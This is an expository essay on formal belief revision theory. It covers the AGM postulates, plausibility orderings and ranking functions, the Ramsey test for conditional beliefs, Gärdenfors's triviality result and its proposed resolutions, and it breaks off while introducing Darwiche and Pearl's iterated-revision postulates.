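# Revising conditional beliefs and revising plain beliefs: why the two need different rules

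## What is a conditional belief, and how does it differ from a plain one?

Belief revision theory is the study of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it receives new information. It grew out of work in the 1970s by philosophers, most notably Isaac Levi, on what makes a change of belief reasonable, and by computer scientists on orderly procedures for updating databases. Most later work starts from the AGM model, named for the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Sven Ove Hansson still describes it as the dominant theory in his July 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006).

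A plain belief is about how things are, for example that the animal in the tree is a bird. A conditional belief is a disposition to come to believe one thing on learning another. Someone who believes the animal is a bird may also be disposed to conclude that it is a bat if they learn that it is not a bird. Two people can have the same plain beliefs but different conditional ones, so the same news can lead them to different conclusions. Theorists broadly agree on how a single piece of news should affect plain beliefs, but agree much less on how it should affect conditional ones.

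### Belief sets and the AGM postulates

The AGM account uses a simple formal language that starts with basic sentences, such as "the animal is a bird" (b) and "the animal is red" (r), and combines them with "not", "and" and "or". A possible world is an assignment of true or false to every basic sentence. These two basic sentences give four worlds: a red bird, a bird that is not red, a red animal that is not a bird, and an animal that is neither.

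An agent's belief set contains all the plain sentences the agent believes and everything that follows logically from them. No real person believes every consequence of what they believe, so Levi took a belief set to record what someone is committed to believing, which is more than they actually have in mind. Each belief set picks out the worlds in which all its beliefs are true. There is one such world for an agent who believes only that the animal is a red bird, and what follows from this, and all four for an agent with no opinion about the animal.

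The language also contains the material conditional A ⊃ B, which is short for "not A, or B". It is false only where A is true and B is false. Despite its name, it is a plain sentence.

When new information fits with what an agent already believes, the agent adds it, draws the consequences, and gives up nothing. Revision is harder when the new information contradicts the old beliefs. Huber (2013), in *Belief Revision I*, gives the example of Sophia, who expects rain on Tuesday and sunshine on Wednesday, and who also believes that weather forecasts are never wrong. She then learns that the forecast predicts rain for both days. She can keep her belief about Tuesday, but she cannot keep both of the others, and logic alone does not determine which one she should drop. If she believes in the reliability of forecasts more firmly than in a sunny Wednesday, she should drop the belief that Wednesday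 will be sunny. This difference in firmness is not itself a member of her belief set.

AGM lays down conditions, the AGM postulates, that any reasonable single revision has to meet, but it does not prescribe one answer in such cases. K is the old belief set, K * A is the belief set after revision by A, and K + A is the result of simply adding A to K and drawing all the consequences. The postulate names below are Huber's; other texts use slightly different ones.

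- **Closure.** K * A contains all its own logical consequences. The agent remains a perfect logician.
- **Success.** K * A contains A. The agent accepts the news.
- **Inclusion.** Everything in K * A is in K + A. Revising never yields more than simply adding the news would.
- **Preservation.** If K does not contain not-A, then K * A contains all of K. News that fits costs the agent nothing.
- **Congruence.** If A and B are logically equivalent, K * A and K * B are the same. Wording makes no difference.
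- **Consistency.** K * A is consistent unless A contradicts itself.
- **Conjunction 1.** Everything in K * (A and B) is in (K * A) + B. Learning two things at once yields nothing beyond learning one and then adding the other.
- **Conjunction 2.** If K * A does not contain not-B, then everything in (K * A) + B is in K * (A and B). When B fits with what the agent believes after learning A, learning both at once loses none of it.

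The Success postulate attracts the most criticism, since a sensible person may find some reports too far-fetched to accept. Hansson surveys several models that let an agent reject its input. The AGM model keeps the postulate, so the only question is what else has to change.

### Does AGM revision change as little as possible?

The usual motive for the AGM postulates is a principle of minimal change, by which an agent who learns something new should give up no more of its old beliefs than it needs to. In *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, Hans Rott collected statements of this principle from most of the leading figures in the field and admitted to having repeated it himself, but argued that the postulates do not rest on it.

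To follow his argument, it helps to ask which postulates protect old beliefs. Preservation does when the new sentence A is consistent with what the agent already believes. Together with Inclusion, Success and Closure, it then requires K * A to equal K + A. But if the agent believes not-A and learns A, Preservation does not apply, and Inclusion does not limit the result because K + A is contradictory and so contains every sentence in the language. The remaining postulates require a consistent, logically closed set that contains A, and they link revisions by different sentences to one another, but they don't require the agent to keep any old belief.

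An agent could therefore follow a drastic policy. When the news fits, it adds the news. When the news conflicts with anything it believes, it throws away its entire stock of beliefs and keeps only the news and what follows from it:

K * A = K + A, if K does not contain not-A; otherwise K * A = the logical consequences of A alone.

Theorists call this full meet revision, and Rott calls it amnesic revision. Jin and Thielscher (2006) take up his point in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised* and stress that this method satisfies all the postulates. If an amnesic agent believes that something is a red bird and then learns that the thing is not a bird, the agent also forgets that the thing is red, along with unrelated facts such as where the agent left its keys.

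Rott proved that when news contradicts an agent's old beliefs, an additional postulate telling it to choose the new belief set that differs least from the old one would not narrow the choice. Suppose an agent believes "red bird" and learns "not a bird". One candidate for its new belief set contains only "not a bird" and its consequences. Another contains "not a bird" and "red" and their consequences. The second looks closer to the old beliefs because it keeps "red", but it also contains "red and not a bird", which the agent did not believe before and which the first candidate lacks. Each candidate therefore differs from the old belief set in a way that the other does not. The same is true of any two distinct candidates. Let A be the news, and let C be a sentence in one candidate but not the other. Only the candidate with C keeps the old belief "not-A or C", and only that candidate adds the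 new belief "A and C". Neither candidate's list of differences contains the other's, so every candidate is minimal by this standard.

One line of defence looks at contraction, the operation of giving up a belief without replacing it. Candidates for contraction are easy to compare because each is a part of the old belief set, and one can be larger than another. Levi proposed to build revision from contraction by first giving up not-A and then adding A. Rott replies that closeness is lost in the second step, because a larger remainder yields a larger new belief set, which contains more of the old beliefs but also more unwarranted new ones. Recovery, a postulate for contraction, comes nearer to a demand for economy. It requires that if an agent gives up a belief and then regains it, everything lost along with it returns. Hansson illustrates a problem with this condition. Someone reads that Cleopatra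 had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had a child at all. When a reliable source reports that she did have a child, Recovery also restores the beliefs that she had a son and a daughter, although the only source for them is the novel.

The principle of minimal change may still be good advice. Rott left that open, since he was disputing the claim that the existing theories embody it. The objection does show that the belief set contains too little information to measure change by, and that whatever leads a sensible agent to keep "red" must come from outside that set.

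### Plausibility orderings

To model conditional beliefs, we add a plausibility ordering, which ranks all possible worlds from most to least plausible, with ties allowed. Any two worlds are comparable, and if u is at least as plausible as v and v at least as plausible as w, then u is at least as plausible as w. The agent's plain beliefs are the sentences true in all the most plausible worlds. Adam Grove (1988), in *Two modellings for theory change*, pictured the ordering as a system of spheres nested around the most plausible worlds, an idea that comes from David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals.

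To revise by A with such an ordering, the agent takes the most plausible worlds in which A is true and believes whatever is true in all of them. Grove's theorem states that, for any belief set K, an operation satisfies the eight AGM postulates if and only if there is a plausibility ordering, with exactly the worlds of K at the top, such that the worlds of K * A are always the most plausible worlds in which A is true. In 1991, Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon proved a version for languages with finitely many basic sentences, which is the version computer scientists usually encounter.

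The recipe satisfies the postulates. If A is true in some of the worlds the agent considers most plausible, the ones where A is true are the most plausible A-worlds, and the outcome is K + A, as Inclusion and Preservation require. For the conjunction postulates, if B is true in some of the most plausible A-worlds, the ones where B is true are also the most plausible worlds where A and B both hold, because any more plausible one would also be a more plausible A-world. If B is true in none of them, (K * A) + B is contradictory, so Conjunction 1 holds trivially and Conjunction 2 does not apply. The other four postulates follow immediately.

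The converse is more surprising, because the postulates never mention an ordering. In a finite language one can recover it by comparing worlds two at a time. Take the sentence that is true in exactly two worlds, v and w, and revise by it. Count v as at least as plausible as w if v is among the worlds that the revised agent still considers possible. The conjunction postulates make these pairwise verdicts fit together. Let u be at least as plausible as v, and v at least as plausible as w, and revise by the sentence true in just u, v and w. At least one of the three must survive. If u did not, then v could not either, or v would have beaten u in their own comparison. That would leave only w, which would then have beaten v. So u survives, and it also survives a comparison with w alone. (Grove's own argument for one half of the theorem contained a slip, and a later note, *On An Error In Grove's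 Proof*, gives two ways to repair it.)

The theorem does not show that AGM revision moves the agent no further than necessary. That conclusion depends on reading "most plausible" as "closest to what the agent used to think", which is natural, but nothing in the formalism forces it. Rott argued that if the postulates contain no idea of economy, a mathematical equivalent of them cannot contain one either. Amnesic revision supports his argument, because it also has an ordering, with only two levels. The worlds compatible with the agent's beliefs are on the top level, and all the others tie below them. When the news rules out the top level, all the remaining worlds in which the news is true are equally plausible, so the agent believes only the news and what follows from it.

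The theorem shows that the postulates require an ordering but don't constrain its shape below the top level, so two agents with the same beliefs can have very different orderings. That shape determines which beliefs an agent keeps when new information conflicts with them.

### Ranking functions and the Ramsey test

Wolfgang Spohn introduced a numerical version of the same idea in 1988. A ranking function κ gives each world a whole number, its degree of implausibility, and gives 0 to at least one world. The rank of a sentence is the rank of its most plausible world, so κ(A) is the smallest number that any A-world receives. The agent believes A when κ(not-A) is greater than 0, and the size of that number measures how firmly the agent believes it. The numbers also permit arithmetic. The rank of B given A is

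κ(B | A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A),

which works much as conditional probability does, with subtraction in place of division.

Any ranking function yields a plausibility ordering if one ignores the sizes of the gaps between ranks, and only the ordering matters for a single revision by a plain sentence. For such a revision, ranking four worlds 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives the same result as ranking them 0, 1, 5 and 40. The gaps matter when ranks have to be combined, and their sizes then need to be justified. Rott (1999), in *Coherence and Conservatism in the Dynamics of Belief*, grants that numerical models are more powerful but works without them because it is so hard to explain satisfactorily where the numbers come from.

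Orderings and ranking functions both make it possible to define a conditional belief exactly. The definition goes back to a suggestion by F. P. Ramsey, which Robert Stalnaker and others developed, and it bears the name of the Ramsey test:

An agent accepts A ⇒ B in a given state exactly when it would believe B after revising that state by A.

A conditional belief, written A ⇒ B, describes how an agent would respond to learning A, whereas A ⊃ B is a sentence that is true or false in each world. Chandler and Booth (2020) state in *Revision by Conditionals* that an agent accepts A ⇒ B when B is true in all the most plausible A-worlds. In terms of a ranking function κ, this means κ(A and B) < κ(A and not-B). A plain belief in B is the limiting case in which A is a logical truth, since learning a logical truth leaves the agent's plain beliefs unchanged.

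### Two agents who agree that the animal is a red bird

Consider an agent in state R and an agent in state N, whose ranking functions differ in a single number.

| World | State R | State N |
|---|---|---|
| bird, red | 0 | 0 |
| bird, not red | 1 | 1 |
| not a bird, red | 2 | 2 |
| not a bird, not red | 3 | 2 |

In both states the only world of rank 0 is the one with the red bird, so the two agents have identical belief sets. Both believe that the animal is a bird and that it is red. They also hold each of these beliefs with the same firmness, "bird" to degree 2 and "red" to degree 1.

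Now both agents learn that the animal is not a bird, which rules out the worlds in the top two rows. The agent in state R still believes that the animal is red, because the best remaining world is the red non-bird, at rank 2. In state N the two remaining worlds tie at rank 2, and the animal is red in only one of them, so the agent believes that it is not a bird and has no view about its colour.

The difference between the two agents is as small as it could be. Up to logical equivalence, there are fifteen consistent things they could learn, one for each non-empty set of worlds, and they respond differently only to "not a bird". If they learn that the animal is not red, for instance, both still believe that it is a bird. In the notation of the Ramsey test, R supports not-b ⇒ r and N does not. N does not support not-b ⇒ not-r either, so an agent can lack a conditional belief without holding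 the opposite one.

Two people with the same belief set can be disposed to revise it in opposite ways, as an example of Hansson's shows. Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry, and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support the subsidy, and that Ms Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. The two pairs of beliefs have the same logical consequences, so Abe and Bob have the same belief set. Then they hear that the party will oppose the subsidy. Abe still expects Ms Smith to vote for it, while Bob now expects her to vote against it. Hansson attributes the difference to which of their beliefs are basic and which are derived. One can equally say that they have different plausibility orderings with the same most plausible worlds.

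The agents in states R and N both believe the plain sentence "if it is not a bird, it is red", read as the material conditional not-b ⊃ r. Read this way, the sentence amounts to "it is a bird or it is red", and both agents believe that the animal is a bird. For the same reason, they both believe not-b ⊃ not-r, and "if it is not a bird, it is a teapot" as well. Anyone who believes A believes every material conditional that starts from not-A, so these beliefs carry no information about what the agent would think if A turned out to be false.

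Chandler and Booth restate the well-known result that an agent that accepts A ⇒ B must believe A ⊃ B, but can believe A ⊃ B without accepting A ⇒ B. The first half is the postulate of Inclusion in another form. If the agent would believe B after learning A, then by Inclusion B already follows from its present beliefs together with A, so A ⊃ B follows from its present beliefs alone. State N is an example that proves the second half, with not-b for A and r for B.

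A conditional belief (the arrow) can differ from a plain belief in A ⊃ B (the hook) only if the agent believes that A is false. Otherwise, revising by A just means adding A to the agent's existing beliefs, so it would come to believe B exactly when it now believes A ⊃ B. Someone who has no idea whether the animal is a bird can therefore use the hook and the arrow interchangeably when thinking about what follows if it is one.

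Chandler and Booth's slogan is that conditional beliefs are "beliefs in material conditionals plus". Ranking functions show what the "plus" is. An agent accepts A ⇒ B when κ(A and B) is smaller than κ(A and not-B), or equivalently when κ(A and not-B) is greater than κ(A). The agent believes A ⊃ B with firmness κ(A and not-B), and not-A with firmness κ(A). So a conditional belief is a material conditional that the agent believes more firmly than the denial of its antecedent. For example, "bird or red" is equivalent to the material conditional "not-bird ⊃ red", and "bird" is the denial of its antecedent. In state R the agent believes "bird or red" to degree 3 and "bird" to degree 2, so it would still believe the disjunction if it gave up "bird". In state N it believes both to degree 2, so giving up "bird" would mean giving up the disjunction too.

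Gärdenfors and Makinson reached the same structure without numbers, using what they called epistemic entrenchment, an ordering of sentences by how reluctant the agent is to give them up. To revise by A, the agent keeps the sentences more entrenched than not-A, adds A, and draws the consequences. Huber presents the theorem that this method is also equivalent to the eight postulates.

Entrenchment suggests a second version of the minimal change principle: when beliefs conflict, give up the less entrenched one. Rott attacked this version too, and state R is his example with the letters changed. The agent in state R believes "red" to degree 1 and "if red, then a bird" (r ⊃ b) to degree 2. Together they imply that the animal is a bird. On learning that it is not, the agent keeps "red" and gives up "if red, then a bird", the opposite of what the two degrees alone would suggest. The agent first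 removes "red" along with everything else that is no more entrenched than "bird", but "red" then follows from "bird or red", which stayed, and "not a bird", which is new.

So revision must work on more than a belief set. Any rule that takes only the belief set and the news as inputs has to treat the agents in states R and N alike. Katsuno and Mendelzon's formulation does this, because it assigns just one ordering to each belief set. Jin and Thielscher report a consensus that this is too strict. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl therefore attached the ordering to the epistemic state, which comprises everything that determines an agent's beliefs and how it would change them. In Booth and Meyer's *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2011), this includes the agent's strategy for revision. The theorem is otherwise unchanged, with one ordering for each state, and both R and N are legitimate.

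Even in that form, AGM determines only which worlds are most plausible after the agent learns A. It leaves the rest of the new ordering open, so it gives little guidance on a second revision, or on how an agent that has just seen a red bird ends up in state R rather than state N.

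## Why can conditionals not simply be added to the belief set?

The agents in states R and N have the same belief set, although only the first accepts not-b ⇒ r, "if it is not a bird, it is red". Adding conditionals to the belief set as sentences would distinguish the two agents, since only the first agent's set would contain not-b ⇒ r. The AGM postulates would then also apply to conditionals. Preservation, for instance, would require an agent to keep all its conditional beliefs whenever new information is consistent with what it already believes.

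Gärdenfors proved in 1986 that if belief sets contain conditionals, and the Ramsey test determines which ones, then revision cannot also satisfy Preservation, except in trivial cases. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, restates the theorem with its background assumptions. Most replies reject one of these assumptions.

### The assumptions

The language now has a sentence A ⇒ B for any sentences A and B, and the Ramsey test becomes a rule about membership:

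A ⇒ B is in K exactly when B is in K * A.

The proof also uses three AGM postulates: Success (the agent accepts the news), Consistency (consistent news leads to a consistent belief set) and Preservation (the agent keeps all its beliefs if the news is consistent with them). Gärdenfors also assumes that if an agent can have the belief set K, it can have K + A, the result of simply adding A to K. The full AGM theory implies this whenever A is consistent with K, since K * A is then the same as K + A.

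Finally, the case must be non-trivial, meaning that at least one belief set is consistent with each of three mutually exclusive sentences. Someone who has seen something move in a tree and does not know whether it was a bird, a bat or a squirrel has such a belief set. A language with only one basic sentence has two possible worlds, too few for three mutually exclusive plain sentences, but two basic sentences are enough. The theorem therefore covers practically any agent that can be in doubt between three possibilities.

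### Monotonicity

The Ramsey test has a consequence called monotonicity:

If K' contains all of K, then K' * A contains all of K * A.

To prove that K' * A contains all of K * A whenever K' contains all of K, take any sentence B in K * A. By the Ramsey test, A ⇒ B is in K, and therefore also in K'. By the Ramsey test again, B is in K' * A.

Monotonicity means that if one person believes everything another does, this will still be so after both learn the same thing. Gärdenfors points out that neither this principle nor the rest of the proof mentions conditionals. The contradiction therefore threatens any monotonic method of revision, whether or not its belief sets contain conditionals.

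### The contradiction

Let A be "it is a bird", B "it is a bat" and C "it is a squirrel", and let K be the belief set of someone with no opinion on any of the three. Nora, Tom and Liv all start from K. Nora learns that the animal is a bird, which gives her K + A. Tom learns only that it is a bird or a bat, which gives him K + (A or B). Liv learns only that it is a bird or a squirrel, which gives her K + (A or C). Then a ranger tells all three that it is a bat or a squirrel (B or C).

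1. The ranger's news is consistent with what Tom believes, since for all he knows the animal is a bat. By Preservation he keeps "A or B", and by Success he accepts "B or C". The animal cannot be both a bird and a squirrel, so these two sentences imply B. Tom concludes that it is a bat, and therefore that it is not a squirrel.
2. By the same reasoning, Liv keeps "A or C", accepts "B or C", and concludes that it is a squirrel and not a bat.
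3. "It is a bird" implies both "it is a bird or a bat" and "it is a bird or a squirrel". Nora's belief set before the ranger spoke therefore contained all of Tom's and all of Liv's. By monotonicity, her new belief set contains all of both their new ones, including "it is not a squirrel" and "it is not a bat".
4. By Success, Nora also believes that it is a bat or a squirrel, so her new belief set is contradictory. But "B or C" does not contradict itself, so Consistency requires her new belief set to be consistent.

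Tom and Liv both reason well here, but the demand on Nora is unreasonable. Tom's conclusion depended on his having ruled out only squirrels, and Liv's on her having ruled out only bats. Nora had ruled out both, but she was wrong about what the animal was, so she must now treat one of the two as possible again.

The plausibility orderings lead to the same result. Before the ranger speaks, Tom accepts "if it is a bat or a squirrel, it is a bat", so he ranks the bat world as more plausible than the squirrel world. Liv ranks them the other way round. No ordering can rank each world above the other, so Nora cannot have the conditional beliefs of both Tom and Liv, although she has all of their plain beliefs.

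News that is compatible with someone's beliefs does not always destroy a conditional belief. Suppose that Tom and Liv, before they meet the ranger, each learn that the animal is a bird. Tom can go on ranking the bat above the squirrel, and Liv the squirrel above the bat. They now have the same plain beliefs but different conditional ones, because they reached them by different routes. Simple addition cannot reproduce this difference. Adding A, "it is a bird", to K, to Tom's belief set or to Liv's gives K + A every time. That is right for plain beliefs, where the order in which compatible pieces of news arrive makes no difference. For conditional beliefs, it forces everyone who comes to believe A to accept all the conditionals that anyone acquired on the way, and some of these conflict.

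The theorem refutes the idea that the AGM postulates apply to conditionals just as they do to other sentences, but it is irrelevant to whether Tom should keep ranking the bat above the squirrel.

Lindström's *The Ramsey Test and the Indexicality of Conditionals* gives a shorter proof that uses only two plain sentences, "it is raining in Uppsala" and "it is snowing in Lund". One person learns the first, another learns the second, and a third learns both. Then all three learn that the two sentences are not both true. By Preservation, the first person still believes that it is raining in Uppsala, and the second still believes that it is snowing in Lund. By monotonicity, the third must believe both sentences and also that they are not both true, which is a contradiction.

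### Is Preservation plausible for conditionals?

Lindström also gives an example that makes the failure look natural. Someone accepts that if there is a storm tomorrow, the old oak tree will still stand. Then they learn that the tree has termites. They can keep all their beliefs about how things are, since the news contradicts none of them, but they would be wise to drop the conditional. Ismail, in *A Reason Maintenance Perspective on Relevant Ramsey Conditionals*, explains more generally that an agent with incomplete information accepts conditionals that lose their support once it knows more.

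Rott, as Ismail reports, drew the more radical conclusion that once belief sets contain conditionals, none of them can be a proper part of another, so monotonicity is true only because there are no cases to test it on. This is easy to see if belief sets also contain the denial of every conditional that the agent does not accept. Suppose that K' contains all of K and one more plain sentence, D. The agent with K does not believe D, so by the Ramsey test it does not accept the conditional "if a logical truth holds, then D", and K contains the denial of that conditional. K' then contains the denial too, but it also contains the conditional, because the agent with K' believes D. So K' is contradictory. Gärdenfors's proof does not need such denials, so his theorem is stronger than this argument.

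### Giving up one of the two principles

Gärdenfors presented his result as a dilemma between the Ramsey test and Preservation, and tentatively gave up the Ramsey test. In 1978 he had used the test to derive a logic of conditionals from principles of belief change that did not include Preservation. Anyone who keeps the test and gives up Preservation can therefore still have a respectable logic of conditionals. But an agent may then lose plain beliefs, as well as conditional ones, when it learns something consistent with all its plain beliefs.

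Under the AGM postulates, the Ramsey test commits anyone who believes both A and C to "if A, then C", even when the two are unrelated. Someone who believes that Oslo is in Norway and that the bus is late would have to accept that if Oslo is in Norway, the bus is late. Gärdenfors considered weaker versions of the test that avoid this consequence, but they also conflict with Preservation.

Lindström and Rabinowicz (1992), in *Belief revision, epistemic conditionals and the Ramsey test*, explored keeping the Ramsey test and weakening Preservation, then the reverse. They also treated revision as a relation instead of a function, so that the same news can lead from one belief state to any of several others.

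Others kept both principles and changed the surrounding logic. Charles Cross and Richmond Thomason, whose proposal Gärdenfors describes, used a logic with four truth values and let agents revise only by basic sentences and their negations. Nobody can then learn the ranger's "bat or squirrel", which blocks the proof but also rules out much ordinary learning. Ismail drops the assumption that belief sets contain all their logical consequences, arguing that no real reasoning system could satisfy it. But most of the theory in the AGM tradition depends on that assumption, including the link between belief sets and possible worlds.

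### Update instead of revision

In all the cases so far, the world stays the same and the agent learns more about it. Katsuno and Mendelzon argued that a different operation, update, is needed when the agent learns that the world has changed. According to *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024), database researchers had already studied update, and Katsuno and Mendelzon clarified how it differs from revision.

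Gärdenfors explains the difference between revision and update with an example from Marianne Winslett. All we know about a room is that it contains a table, a book and a magazine, and that either the book or the magazine is on the table, but not both. If someone then reports that the book was on the table all along, we conclude that the magazine was not. This is revision, and it obeys Preservation because we keep "not both". If instead a robot puts the book on the table, we update, and nothing follows about the magazine, which may have been there before and may be there still. Hansson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes marking the difference with points in time, so that the report adds "the book is on the table" for the earlier time and learning of the robot's action adds it for the later time.

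Revision takes the agent's belief set as a whole and selects the most plausible worlds in which the news is true. Update takes each world compatible with the agent's beliefs, finds the closest worlds to it in which the news is true, and combines the results. The example has two starting worlds. If the book was already on the table, nothing changes. If the magazine was there, the closest world in which the book is on the table has both on it. After the update, the agent considers both outcomes possible. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (2026) treats this world-by-world, or "pointwise", procedure as the distinctive feature of update.

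This also explains why update is compatible with the Ramsey test. If K' contains all of K, every world compatible with K' is compatible with K. An update of K' therefore reaches only worlds that the same update of K also reaches. Whatever is true in all the worlds reached from K is then true in all those reached from K', as monotonicity requires. Instead of Preservation, update satisfies the condition that the update of a disjunction is the disjunction of the updates.

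If the ranger's news is an update, it means that there is a bat or a squirrel in the tree now, whatever was there before. Tom believed it was a bird or a bat, but he can no longer conclude that it is a bat, because a bird may have flown off and a squirrel taken its place. Step 1 of the proof therefore fails, and Nora never receives conflicting instructions. Gärdenfors notes that Michael Morreau used update in the Ramsey test to reason about plans, and that combining the two is consistent.

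As a reply to the theorem, though, it addresses a different question. If the ranger is correcting a misidentification and nothing in the tree has moved, Tom should conclude that it was a bat, and update gives him the wrong answer. The conditionals are different as well. Lindström contrasts "if the butler did not do it, then the gardener did" with "if the butler hadn't done it, then the gardener would have". A detective with two suspects can accept the first without the second. The first expresses how the detective would revise their beliefs on clearing the butler, while the second is about what would have happened if the butler hadn't done it. Morreau's conditionals, about what would result if an agent did something, are closer to the second kind. Conditional beliefs are dispositions to change one's mind on learning something, so they are of the first kind, and for them the conflict with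 Preservation remains.

### Conditionals whose content depends on the believer

Lindström's own answer keeps both the Ramsey test and Preservation, and even lets conditionals be true or false. What he rejects is the assumption that a conditional sentence expresses the same thing whoever accepts it. He gives a pair of sentences:

- If Bizet and Verdi were compatriots, Verdi was French.
- If Bizet and Verdi were compatriots, Bizet was Italian.

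Someone who knows that Bizet was French but not where Verdi came from can say something true with the first conditional and would reject the second. For someone who knows only that Verdi was Italian, the reverse is true. These two people are like Tom and Liv, and anyone who knows both nationalities is in the same position as Nora.

On this account, a belief state sets the standard of similarity between worlds, and A ⇒ B is true in a world, relative to that state, when B is true in the A-worlds most similar to that world. The proof of monotonicity then fails. If one person accepts A ⇒ B and another believes everything the first does, the second accepts what A ⇒ B expresses for the first. But the same sentence may express something else for the second person, so the Ramsey test does not allow the conclusion that the second would believe B after revising by A. Lindström proves that the Ramsey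 test and Preservation can hold together in non-trivial systems, as long as Preservation concerns what the sentences express.

The approach has two drawbacks. Success no longer holds for every sentence, because a conditional may express a different proposition after the revision from the one the agent accepted. It is also hard to see how two people with different beliefs could disagree about a conditional, since the one who asserts it and the one who denies it may be talking about different propositions.

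### Levi: conditionals are not objects of belief

Levi (1988), in *Iteration of Conditionals and the Ramsey Test*, answered that the error was putting conditionals in the belief set. He took a belief set to be a standard of serious possibility, meaning that the agent regards as seriously possible exactly what the set does not rule out. This led him to a version of the conflict that needs no conditionals. Suppose an agent has no opinion about whether the animal is a bird, and so judges that it is possibly not one. If the agent then learns that the animal is a bird, it has to withdraw that judgement, even though the news was consistent with everything it believed about the animal. If such judgements belonged to the belief set, Preservation would fail. Abandoning the Ramsey test for conditionals would therefore not be enough to escape the conflict.

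Levi concludes that judgements of possibility are neither true nor false, and that the same goes for conditionals. Someone who accepts A ⇒ B expresses the judgement that the falsity of B would not be a serious possibility relative to the belief set they would have after revising by A. Truth values matter here because Levi holds that an inquirer should never deliberately exchange a truth for a falsehood. If "possibly not a bird" had a truth value, an agent with no opinion on whether an animal was a bird would have to count that sentence as true and its denial as false. On learning that the animal was a bird, the agent would have to give up the sentence it regarded as true and accept the one it regarded as false. If neither sentence has a truth value, this change does not exchange a truth for a falsehood.

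Levi allows people to list the conditionals they accept, but the list is a second set that depends on the belief set, and changes in it are "parasitic" on changes in the belief set. Preservation holds for the belief set and can fail for the list without causing a contradiction. Horacio Arló-Costa and Levi later stated a two-level Ramsey test along these lines, and Ismail shows where it stops the proof. Nora's plain beliefs include all of Tom's, but her list of conditionals need not include all of his. *Conditionals and the Revision of Belief*, a 1993 dissertation from Columbia University, agrees with Levi and attributes the contradiction to writing conditionals and judgements of possibility explicitly into the representation of belief.

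The main objection concerns nested conditionals, which are conditionals inside conditionals, such as "if it is a mammal, then if it can fly, it is a bat". Levi's version of the Ramsey test applies only when both parts are plain sentences, so it does not cover them. Gärdenfors regarded this as a serious loss, and Lindström counts handling them as an advantage of his own theory. Levi was "mystified" that so many authors cared about nested conditionals, and offered a separate account of some sentences with this grammatical form. But to accept A ⇒ (B ⇒ C) is to be disposed to accept B ⇒ C after learning A, and so to believe C after learning first A and then B. Nested conditionals therefore describe how an agent's conditional beliefs change when it learns a plain fact, and a theory of repeated revision needs some way of stating this even if these sentences are neither true nor false.

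### Restricting AGM to plain sentences

One can accept Levi's division of labour without accepting his view of truth. Craig Boutilier and others apply the AGM postulates only to an agent's plain beliefs, which leaves open whether conditionals have truth values. Friedman and Halpern give a reason for this restriction in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*. Plain sentences describe an environment that stays the same while the agent learns about it, but sentences about the agent's own beliefs cannot be held fixed in a theory of how those beliefs change. The contradiction disappears if agents learn only plain sentences and the AGM rule for news consistent with existing beliefs applies only to plain sentences, however rich the rest of the language is.

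This reply is the most useful one for the problem of conditional beliefs because it leaves the AGM theory of plain beliefs intact and keeps the Ramsey test as the link between an agent's conditional beliefs and its dispositions. Kern-Isberner, in *Conditional indifference and conditional preservation*, also holds that conditionals differ substantially from plain beliefs and need their own treatment. But the restriction gives up the benefit of putting conditionals into the belief set. The AGM postulates again do not determine what happens to the conditionals, even when the news is consistent with what the agent already believes. Suppose Tom, who believes that the animal is a bird or a bat, learns that it is a bird. The table gives his ranks before the news and three states he could be in afterwards.

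| World | Tom before | Keeps his ranking | Loses it | Reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| squirrel | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

He believes that the animal is a bird in all three states, so the postulates permit each of them. If the ranger now tells him that it is actually a bat or a squirrel, he will conclude that it is a bat in the first state, have no view on which it is in the second, and conclude that it is a squirrel in the third, although nothing he has learned favoured a squirrel over a bat.

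## Which conditional beliefs should survive learning a plain fact?

Tom's three possible states differ only in how he would respond to the news that the animal is not a bird after all. The AGM postulates leave this kind of response open. They do settle a second revision when the two pieces of news fit together. Suppose an agent learns A and then B, and B is consistent with what it believes by then. In that case

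(K * A) * B = K * (A and B),

so the agent ends up with the beliefs it would have formed on learning both at once. Freund and Lehmann (1994), in *Belief revision and rational inference*, derive this from four of the postulates. Conjunction 1 and Conjunction 2 make K * (A and B) equal to (K * A) + B, and Inclusion and Preservation make (K * A) * B equal to the same set. The result extends to any number of reports, as Friedman and Halpern point out in *Belief Revision: A Critique*, provided that none of them contradicts what the agent believes when it arrives.

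If B does contradict what the agent believes after learning A, the postulates allow almost any result. Freund and Lehmann attribute this to the form of the postulates. When a postulate compares two revisions, both start from the same belief set K, so no postulate relates revisions of K to revisions of K * A. Friedman and Halpern describe the same gap in terms of orderings. AGM revision needs one plausibility ordering for each belief set, and the orderings for different belief sets need not be related. An agent that learns A may therefore reorder all the worlds below the most plausible ones.

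### A woman who seems smart and rich

Darwiche and Pearl use a story to show how badly such an agent can behave. We meet a woman who sounds smart and looks rich, and we believe that she is both. We see no connection between the two, so we would still think she was rich if she turned out not to be smart, and still think she was smart if she turned out to be poor. Then we get evidence that she is not smart, and we go on believing that she is rich. It would be strange to stop believing this on learning that the evidence was wrong and she is smart after all.

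The AGM postulates allow it. The ranks in the table come from *Darwiche & Pearl (1997)*, the documentation of a code library that formalises Darwiche and Pearl's work. In the documentation, the ranks belong to four unnamed worlds.

| World | Before | After "she is not smart" |
|---|---|---|
| smart, rich | 0 | 2 |
| smart, poor | 1 | 1 |
| not smart, rich | 1 | 0 |
| not smart, poor | 2 | 1 |

When this agent learns that the woman is not smart, it moves to the most plausible world in which that is true, and still believes that she is rich. If it then learns that she is smart, the most plausible remaining world is the one in which she is smart and poor, so the agent now believes that she is poor, although it has learned nothing about her money. Both revisions obey all eight postulates.

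AGM requires only that "not smart, rich" be alone at the top of the new ordering. The other three worlds can follow in any order, with or without ties, which gives thirteen possible orderings, including the one in the table.

### From belief sets to epistemic states

Darwiche and Pearl proposed four extra postulates, C1 to C4, to exclude such behaviour. In their first version, from 1994, revision was still an operation on belief sets. C2 was the postulate that dealt with cases like the woman's:

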